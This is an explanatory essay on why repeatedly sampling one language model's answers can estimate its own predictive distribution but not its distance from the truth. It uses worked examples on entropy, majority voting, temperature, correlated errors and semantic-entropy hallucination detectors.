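# Why sampling one predictive distribution cannot reveal uncertainty a model does not represent

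## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what it means to sample a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A popular way to judge whether an answer deserves trust is to ask the model the same question, say, twenty times and see how far the answers agree. This agreement reflects the model's own probabilities, which may or may not be close to the truth. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that tries to attach reliable error bars to predictions, have terms for distinguishing what a model's probabilities are from how accurate they are. They have not used these terms very consistently, so the terms need careful explanation.

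### From parameters to answers

A language model is in essence a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The formula takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. As *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes, a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. It exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The program selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs the formula again.

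The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose a model is asked what year the Battle of Naseby took place. If it gives "16" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and "45" a probability of 0.6 after "16", then "1645" has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. "It took place in 1645" is a different string with the same meaning, so *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) follows earlier work in grouping answers by meaning and adding up the probabilities within each group. The result is the model's *predictive distribution*, which is the set of probabilities that one model with fixed parameters gives to the possible answers to one question.

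Writing this distribution down is usually impossible. An answer can be phrased in too many ways, and current models often produce pages of reasoning first, so the probability of "1645" is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could end there. *Repeated sampling* estimates the probability without computing this sum. It means drawing several answers to the same prompt from one model, each in a fresh context, because seeing an earlier answer would shift the probabilities of the next. If 54 answers out of 100 mean 1645, the estimate is 0.54.

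*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure, which turns probabilities into text. Repeated sampling holds the input and the parameters constant, so the token probabilities at any given point in a text are constant too. All the variation then comes from drawing tokens from those probabilities.

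*Temperature* is a sampling setting, T. The program divides every score by T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.67 and 0.33. The draws follow the model's own probabilities only at T = 1. When T is close to zero, the program takes the most probable token every time, so a hundred identical answers are evidence only of the setting. Readers therefore need to know the temperature to interpret a count of agreeing answers.

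Two formulas recur throughout the subject. The *entropy* of a distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. For a fair coin it is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

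KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

If a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, the divergence is her average extra penalty for forecasting q when outcomes follow p. For example, if a coin is fair and she gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though it is commonly called one.

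### Chance and ignorance

Someone about to toss a fair coin gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who can't remember whether the Battle of Naseby was in 1643 or 1645 might also give each year a probability of one half. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but only the uncertainty about the date can be removed by looking up the answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of the Swahili word "kichwa". A reader who doesn't know Swahili and is told that the word means either "head" or "tail" faces the same two options as with a coin toss, but can quickly look up the answer.

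Researchers call the coin's kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* (relating to chance) and the forgotten date's kind *epistemic* (relating to knowledge). For language models, Shorinwa and colleagues contrast tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would let a model predict exactly, with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. That digit is 5, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 6.

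The distinction is older than machine learning. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) connect it to the long-running debate between frequentists, who see probability as the long-run frequency of events, and Bayesians, who see it as a degree of belief. Their example is the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was a fact the planners did not know, while the raid's success depended largely on chance. Engineers found the distinction useful for estimating risks. According to the National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert committee on seismic hazard wanted analysts to treat the two kinds separately throughout and to show users the epistemic part in full. In machine learning, the terms became popular after work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025).

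### Where the line falls

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, but this leaves open what could reduce it. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept that the answer depends on whoever builds the model. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she does not.

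Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what information is taken as given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of data points that overlap when plotted by a single measurement, so nobody can tell for certain which group a point in the middle belongs to. Adding another measurement separates the groups, which shows that the apparent randomness came from missing information. A chatbot can get missing information mid-conversation by asking a follow-up question. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, describes the resulting confusion over how to classify the uncertainty before the follow-up, which is irreducible given the text so far but reducible given that the chatbot could ask.

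Uncertainty also depends on the class of models. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will have some error no matter how much data is available. Some authors classify this error as aleatoric uncertainty because more data cannot remove it, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it as epistemic because a better choice of model would. They add that for very flexible models such as deep networks, this error may be small enough to ignore, though the uncertainty from having too little data remains.

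Even "more data" is ambiguous, because it can mean more data of the same kind or data from a different source. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, has a construction that amounts to the following. Someone tosses a coin once and leaves it lying in room B. All the training data come from room A and record unrelated tosses. A million more records from room A would leave the probability of heads at one half, but one look into room B would show how the coin landed. This uncertainty is ignorance by any sensible standard, yet more training data of the same kind would never remove it. A language model asked about a village that its training text never mentions is in much the same position.

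We can suppose that a question put to a language model, with its wording fixed, has a *true answer distribution*. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains even for someone who knows that distribution. Tomov and colleagues contrast the hormone missing in type 1 diabetes, where insulin should get all the probability, with the medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where several answers are right and some are likelier than others. To assign probabilities in such cases, they counted how often facts occur together in text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 counts for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63. Some such choice of reference is necessary before anyone can say that a model's probabilities are wrong, though one may doubt that the "truth" about naming a princess is a ratio of counts, and other texts would give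 a different ratio.

### The gap from the truth, and the models still in the running

Write p\* for the true answer distribution and p for the model's predictive distribution. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the *gap from the truth*, KL(p\*‖p). The definition comes with exact bookkeeping. Penalise the model like the forecaster above, and its average penalty is

H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

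Here H(p\*) is the aleatoric part, which remains even for a perfect model, and the divergence is what the actual model adds. *DEUP* (2021) had already defined a predictor's epistemic uncertainty as its expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the entropy-plus-divergence split to a language model's next token.

The coin and the battle give four cases:

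| Question | Truth p\* | Model p | Aleatoric part H(p\*) | Gap KL(p\*‖p) | Model's own entropy H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Fair coin | heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | heads 0.9, tails 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Naseby | 1645 for certain | 1643 at 0.5, 1645 at 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Naseby | 1645 for certain | 1643 at 0.99, 1645 at 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

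The bottom row shows a *confident error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. It has the largest gap and the smallest entropy in the table.

Computing the gap requires p\*, which is unknown outside benchmarks. Many researchers therefore define epistemic uncertainty as the spread of predictions across all the models that remain plausible after training. This definition requires a *posterior over parameters*, a probability distribution over parameter settings given the training data.

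For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the prior, the weights assigned before any toss, treats all three as equally likely. Two tosses both come up heads. The three models gave that outcome probabilities of 1/16, 4/16 and 9/16. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching probability and rescales, so the posterior puts 7% on 1/4, 29% on 1/2 and 64% on 3/4. All three models are still possible, and they give different probabilities for the next toss. After a thousand tosses, one of them would have practically all the weight.

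To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this average no longer shows how much the person knows about the coin. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows for certain that the coin is fair.

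For a neural network, a "setting" is a list of millions or billions of numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks. Ordinary training produces one setting and no record of the alternatives. Even an exact posterior would depend on the choice of prior, unlike the gap from the truth, which has a definite value whether or not anyone knows it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) conclude that nothing like a ground truth exists for a learner's epistemic uncertainty in the posterior sense.

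Either the gap or the spread can be large while the other is small, so it is a mistake to treat them as one quantity under one name, as researchers often do. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) describe both cases in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. If the class of models is too simple or the prior is badly wrong, all the plausible models can share the same mistake, which makes the spread small and the gap large. Where data are scarce, a model can also match the truth by luck, so that its gap is zero even though the plausible models differ widely. Nothing in the data could have revealed that luck. They propose averaging the model's excess loss over all the truths that remain plausible. With squared error, this equals the variance of those truths plus the squared distance between their mean and the model's prediction. They tested 17 estimation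 methods on tables of real inputs with artificial targets, for which they could compute the right answer, and most of the methods tracked the spread more closely than the full quantity. They did not test language models, but a mistake shared by all the plausible models would be just as invisible among language models.

A position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), recommends reading spread-based estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is sound advice against complacency, but the spread is not a lower bound on how far the models' average prediction is from the truth. For example, if one model is certain that a fair coin will land heads and another is certain it will land tails, they disagree as much as two models can, yet their average prediction matches the coin's true probabilities exactly.

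Most people who use a language model have only one model, with fixed parameters. They don't have p\* or a posterior, but they can sample as many answers from the model as they are willing to pay for. Can those answers estimate the aleatoric part, the gap from the truth, the disagreement among models that training might equally well have produced, or only the entropy of the model's own distribution?

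## Why more samples from one model do not measure its ignorance

Repeated sampling estimates a model's predictive distribution and anything calculated from it, such as its entropy. Sampling alone cannot estimate how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric, how far the distribution is from the truth, or how much plausible models disagree. Training fixes the model's probabilities, so the samples depend only on those probabilities and not on the right answer.

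### What the samples converge to

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.3. If each sample starts from a fresh context, the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and each has a 0.7 chance of being this answer. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples with this answer approaches 0.7, rather than the true 0.3, as the number of samples grows.

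For n samples, the standard error of this share (roughly, its typical distance from 0.7) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is about 0.145 for 10 samples and 0.0145 for 1,000. The distance from the truth behaves differently. If p is the model's probability for this answer and p\* is the true one, the average squared distance between the share and p\* is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − p\*)²

Going from 10 samples to 1,000 cuts the first term from 0.021 to 0.00021. The second term stays at 0.16 because it is the square of the 0.4 difference between the model's probability and the true one. The typical error therefore falls only from 0.43 to 0.40. A 95% confidence interval calculated from 1,000 samples will be about 0.67 to 0.73, which is a good estimate of the model's probability but far from the true one.

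Other statistics have the same problem, including the share of the most common answer, the average similarity between pairs of answers, and the entropy after grouping answers by meaning. As the number of samples grows, each converges to a value that depends only on the predictive distribution. Tomov and colleagues, who drew 30 samples per question, note that their estimates would converge to the model's own distribution over meanings.

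The argument also works for small numbers of samples. The probability of any set of samples is a product of the model's probabilities, so changing p\* without changing the model would leave every possible set of samples as likely as before. Therefore, no statistic of the samples can distinguish one p\* from another.

Majority voting runs into this limit as well. Researchers often sample many answers to a problem and keep the most common one, a practice they call self-consistency. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, studied what the vote returns as the number of samples goes to infinity. In one of their examples, a model answers 42 with a probability of 70% and 105 with a probability of 30%. The vote then settles on 42, whether or not 42 is right. It also settles quickly. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), if there are m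 possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by γ, then K votes return the leader with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2)

Here the lead is 0.4, so a hundred votes return 42 more than 99.9% of the time.

If a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the result less accurate. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that the right answer's chance of winning the vote approaches zero as the number of samples grows. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, one sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

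Komiyama and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop sampling, which weighs the evidence that the leading answer so far is the "true majority", meaning the majority in the model's distribution. Such rules can save a lot of money because the later samples add so little. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated one on stored answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Stopping at a consensus took about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority was wrong about 60% of the time either way.

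More samples do help if something outside the model can recognise a right answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts this setting, where any nonzero probability on the right answer is useful, with voting. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1, then 50 samples include it at least once with a probability of 0.995. A vote would usually discard it in favour of a more probable wrong answer, but a proof checker or a set of software tests could pick it out, because the checker or tests supply the information about which answer is right.

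### One prediction, many possible truths

Infinitely many samples would reveal the predictive distribution p exactly. But Tomov and colleagues prove that if the truth could be any distribution at all, nothing about p, including how flat or peaked it is, can show how far it is from the truth. For any p over K answers, where K is at least 2, one possible truth makes the gap zero and another makes it at least log K.

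The proof takes a few lines. For the first truth, choose p itself, since the divergence of a distribution from itself is zero. For the second, find the answer to which the model gives its lowest probability, p_min, and let the truth put everything on that answer. The other answers then contribute nothing to the divergence, because the truth gives them no probability. What remains is

KL(p\*‖p) = 1 × log(1 / p_min) = −log p_min

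K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be greater than 1/K, so the smallest, p_min, is at most 1/K, and −log p_min is at least log K. Any function of p, such as its entropy, has just one value for this p, so it cannot match the gap under both truths.

Take a question with four possible answers, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.94. Here are four truths that could lie behind the question:

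| True answer distribution | Aleatoric part H(p\*) | Gap KL(p\*‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.25 for each answer | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| First answer for certain | 0 | 0.36 |
| Fourth answer for certain | 0 | 2.30 |

A hundred samples would contain about 70 copies of the first answer and 10 of each of the others, whichever row describes the world. The proposition guarantees a gap of at least log 4, or 1.39, for the worst-case truth. The actual gap is 2.30 because the model's lowest probability is 0.1 rather than 0.25.

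This worst-case result does not measure how often the right answer is the one a model considers least likely, which should be rare for a well-trained model. Outside knowledge also narrows the possibilities. If the user knows that exactly one answer is right, the gap must be either 0.36 or 2.30. But she can't tell which without knowing whether the first answer is right, and she presumably asked the model because she didn't know that.

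### Two coins with the same forecast

The other common definition of epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among plausible models. Samples from one model cannot measure this disagreement because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman pointed out, an average over hypotheses hides how much the forecaster knows.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate this with two coins. Imagine a forecaster who knows that one coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and she considers these equally likely. For the fair coin, her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. For the trick coin it is

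0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

She makes the same forecast for both coins, but she knows much less about the trick coin. She would learn everything about it from a single toss, while she has nothing left to learn about the fair one.

Now suppose we ask her to simulate the next toss a hundred times, and she forgets each simulation before the next. She will report about 50 heads for either coin, even though the trick coin would actually land the same way all hundred times. Sampling a language model a hundred times in fresh contexts likewise simulates the first toss a hundred times, whereas a forecast for two tosses together would distinguish the coins.

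A good track record does not show that a forecaster knows her coins. Forecasters are *calibrated* if their probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about half the tosses to which they give a 50% chance of heads land heads. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out that a calibrated model might predict 50% because the coin is fair, or because the model cannot distinguish between coins with opposite biases. Suppose a bag contains identical-looking coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. A forecast of 50% for each coin is perfectly calibrated, yet the gap from the truth is 0.37 for every coin.

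Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the text that actually came next. When the training text leaves open which of several dates is right, the model scores best by spreading its probability over them, much as it would for a question with several right answers. Its final output is a single set of probabilities, which doesn't show how much of the spread comes from ignorance.

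### Why a higher temperature does not help

If a model gives the same answer every time, raising the temperature will make other answers appear, whether or not the original answer was right. Temperature transforms the model's existing token probabilities by a fixed formula, so the new distribution contains no further information about the world.

Suppose the four answers of the model above, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, are single tokens. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.94 for the first answer and 0.02 for each of the others, with an entropy of 0.28. A temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.27. A user can get any entropy between zero and log 4, the maximum for four answers, by adjusting the temperature without changing what the model has learned.

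Flattening the distribution can bring the model closer to the truth or take it further away. If the fourth answer is certainly right, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the gap from 2.30 to 1.73. If the original probabilities were exactly right, it increases the gap from 0 to 0.11. We cannot tell from the samples which has happened.

Raising the temperature does little to correct a confident error. The earlier model that put the Battle of Naseby in 1643 with a probability of 0.99 still gives that wrong year a probability of 0.91 at a temperature of 2. For a single token, no temperature can change the order of the candidates, because raising every probability to the same positive power keeps larger ones larger. For longer answers, a higher temperature may change which answer is most probable, because each answer's probability is a sum over many chains of reasoning. *On the Effect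 of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* concludes that there is no systematic reason for more varied sampling to improve a majority vote, and that it may lower the right answer's rank.

Developers sometimes choose a temperature that makes a model's confidence match its accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. This can make the model's probabilities better calibrated on average. But the improvement comes from the known answers, and using one temperature for all questions cannot distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin.

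### A hundred answers from one witness

Agreement between witnesses is usually strong evidence. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and we have no prior reason to favour either answer. If all five say yes, the probability that they are right is

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.999

Each witness multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8/0.2, or four, so five of them bring the odds to 1,024 to 1.

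Now suppose that a model has the fact right with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise has picked up one misconception which it always repeats. We ask it a hundred times and get a hundred identical answers. This outcome was certain if the model has the fact right, and it was equally certain if the model has the misconception. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

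The first answer gave odds of four to one, and the other 99 left them there.

Samples from one model are independent once we know the model's probabilities, because one sample then doesn't help us predict the next. But if we don't know whether the model has the fact right, the samples aren't independent evidence about that fact, because they share a common cause and their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same problem with voters. People who cast secret ballots do not influence one another, but they may have read the same misleading evidence, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

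According to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. In practice, making voters independent requires holding their common causes fixed. But then, according to the encyclopedia entry, the assumption that each voter is more likely right than wrong tends to fail, because on some questions the shared evidence is misleading and most voters are more likely wrong than right. When a language model's parameters and prompt are fixed, its samples are exactly independent, but on a question where the model has a misconception, each sample is likely to be wrong.

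*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. In the misconception example that limit is 0.8, and the model reaches it with one sample.

Real errors are seldom either wholly shared or wholly independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses a measure from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, for the cases in between. If the errors of n estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

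n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred estimates are worth about two, and no number of them is worth more than two. With a correlation of 1, as in the misconception example, they are worth one. The effect is familiar from people: averaging several guesses by the same person helps less than averaging guesses by different people.

The assumption that a model always repeats its mistake is extreme. If some of its mistakes scatter over many answers, agreement among samples makes those mistakes unlikely. If a model were wrong on 20% of questions, half from repeated misconceptions and half from scattered guesses, a long run of identical answers would raise the probability of being right from 0.8 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Further samples would not raise it more, because they cannot rule out a misconception.

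Identical answers are therefore weaker evidence of correctness when misconceptions are common, and on hard questions they can be very common. Ding analysed samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On several questions, every participant who tried them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples. Ding notes that some of the official answers may be wrong. The participants also did not ask GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. In a smaller test with 10 samples per question, 36% of the high-agreement answers from Claude Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model that reasons before answering,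 were still wrong.

The prompt can be a common cause too. Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions twice. For 44% of those questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer differed across the original order and the two shuffled ones. Fifty samples with one ordering are all subject to any bias from that ordering, so they may agree on an answer partly because of its position in the list.

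Better models may not make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most probable response. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much less frequent, while unanimous errors stayed about level or increased slightly. If this continued, unanimous errors would make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

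Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which affects how many errors they counted as unanimous. Suppose a wrong answer is a single token with a probability of 0.8, and one rival has the remaining 0.2. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples give the wrong answer 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, they do so 40% of the time. Some of the errors classed as unanimous would therefore probably have shown some variation at a temperature of 1, although this does not explain why scattered errors became less common in larger models and unanimous ones did not.

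### Information that repeated answers leave out

The argument so far covers only what we can infer from repeated single answers to one prompt. A model also has hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the prompt and the output. Two models can have identical predictive distributions but different activations, so the proposition about functions of p does not apply to functions of the activations.

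Tan and colleagues found some evidence that a model's activations help detect its errors. They trained probes, small networks that read the activations and predict whether the model's answer is wrong. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On unanimous errors, probes trained and tested on the same kind of question scored between 0.75 and 0.86, while the entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning, scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Entropy scored low partly because the errors were chosen for having no variation, while some of the right answers did vary. This selection did not put the probes at the same disadvantage, and they could also learn from hundreds of answers already marked right or wrong, which repeated sampling does not use. It is unclear how widely the probes' results apply, because Tomov and colleagues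 found that probes did much worse on questions with several right answers.

The argument also doesn't cover answers that depend on earlier answers. If a model sees one answer before it predicts another, the change in its probabilities may carry information that no single prediction contains. The forecaster would change her forecast completely after seeing one toss of the trick coin, but not at all after seeing one toss of the fair coin. Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this difference, but it requires pairs of real answers to the same question so that the model can learn how much one answer should change its prediction of the other.

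## When agreement between samples is still a useful warning

Detectors that rely on repeated sampling catch many errors in practice, even though a model's samples cannot show how far it is from the truth. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy, the best-known of these detectors, on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored 0.79 on average at ranking wrong answers as more suspect than right ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The impossibility proof allows the truth to be any distribution, but most test questions have a single right answer, and models get many of them right. These two facts provide information about the truth that the samples lack, so disagreement between samples can signal a wrong answer.

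### Counting meanings instead of sentences

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a model's distribution over meanings, so that a model would not look uncertain when only its phrasing varies.

Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so those two go in separate groups. A smaller language model checks for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found its judgements 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, merging the first two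 reduces the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

Some services do not reveal probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also use a version that only counts answers. Suppose that out of ten answers about the Battle of Naseby, six mean 1645, three mean 1643 and one means 1644. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy of ten sampled answers is zero if all ten agree and 2.30 nats if all ten differ. A user picks a threshold and distrusts the answers when the entropy exceeds it.

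The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree for most purposes. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

### What ten samples miss

Small samples usually give too low an estimate of semantic entropy because they miss some of the rarer meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate puts the total probability of unseen species at about the share of observations that are the only one of their species. In the Naseby example, 1644 appears once in ten answers, so about 10% of the model's probability should belong to years that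 did not appear. A standard correction scales the observed shares down by this amount and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten would often miss, which raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06.

The shortfall can be much larger. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with those from a hundred, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On biomedical questions, many of which had several acceptable answers, the plain count was typically off by about 1.3 to 1.4 nats. Their version of the correction more than halved the average squared error.

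An estimate that is too low can still rank questions in roughly the right order, which is enough to flag the most uncertain ones with a threshold. This is probably why Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Unanimous answers are harder to interpret. If all ten answers agree, no meaning appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing correction changes nothing and the estimate stays at zero. But a model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.8 will produce that answer in all ten samples 11% of the time. More samples would reveal its other answers.

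### Why disagreement is a warning when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about questions with exactly one right answer. For such questions, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the gap from the truth is −log p(right answer), so a large gap means the model gives the right answer a low probability.

Their theorem about high entropy is the simpler one. A distribution with high entropy cannot put nearly all its probability on one answer. Let α be the highest probability that any answer can have if there are K possible answers and the entropy is at least δ. The right answer is one of the K, so its probability is at most α as well, and therefore

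gap ≥ −log α

With three possible years and an entropy of 0.90, α is about 0.64, which leaves 0.18 for each of the other two. The gap must be at least 0.44. A single answer from this model has at least a 36% chance of being wrong, whichever year is right. The warning weakens with more possible answers. With a thousand, the same entropy could come from a probability of 0.91 on one answer and the rest spread across many rare alternatives.

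Low entropy gives no such certainty. It guarantees that some answer has a high probability, but that answer may be wrong. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ. If the top answer is right, the gap is at most −log γ, which is small. If it is wrong, the right answer has at most 1 − γ, so the gap is at least −log(1 − γ), which is large. The theorem limits how often the bad case can occur. If L is the model's average loss (its average gap, on these questions) and P is the share of questions with an entropy of at most δ, then the gap is small on at least this fraction of the low-entropy questions:

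1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P)

For example, an entropy of at most 0.056 guarantees that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99. The gap is then at most 0.01 if that answer is right and at least 4.61 if it is wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and 60% of questions meet the entropy threshold. Gaps of 4.61 or more can occur on at most 0.3 / 4.61, or 6.5%, of all questions, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.3. Even if all of those questions meet the threshold, at most 6.5 / 60, or 11%, of the confident answers are wrong. With an average loss of 1.5, the limit would be 54%, which is too high to be reassuring.

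Disagreement between samples is a warning about the question at hand, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the model does well on similar questions. Measuring the model's average loss requires questions with known answers, as the samples alone don't provide it. Average loss on easy trivia is a poor guide to performance on graduate-level science, where Ding found that agreement was often misleading.

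### When several answers are right

Both theorems assume the gap is −log p(right answer), which makes no sense when there are several right answers. For the question about a princess in *Frozen*, the true probabilities are 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that matches them exactly has an entropy of 0.63 and a gap of zero, so high entropy no longer implies a large gap.

The argument about low entropy fails where it divides confident answers into two cases. A model that says Elsa with a probability of 0.99 and Anna with 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.06. Its top answer is right, yet its gap is 0.89, far above the 0.01 that would follow from the theorem for a right answer. The average loss also becomes less useful, because it includes the entropy of the true distribution. Even a perfect model would have a substantial loss on ambiguous questions, and training would push it to spread its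 probability across answers. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, detectors that did well on single-answer trivia did little better than chance on one set of ambiguous questions.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If the user would accept any princess, the model that always says Elsa is satisfactory, and the perfect model's varied answers cause a false alarm. If a doctor wants to know which treatments are in common use, a model that always names the same one is misleading even though it never gives a wrong answer.

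### Errors that the method was never meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a similar-looking wrong one. They exclude confident errors, which a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails in a systematic way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however one asks the question, so readers need to check how each paper defines the term.

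Semantic entropy did little better than chance, or worse, on the unanimous errors that Tan and colleagues collected, but it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports a score of only 0.58, using five samples per question, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

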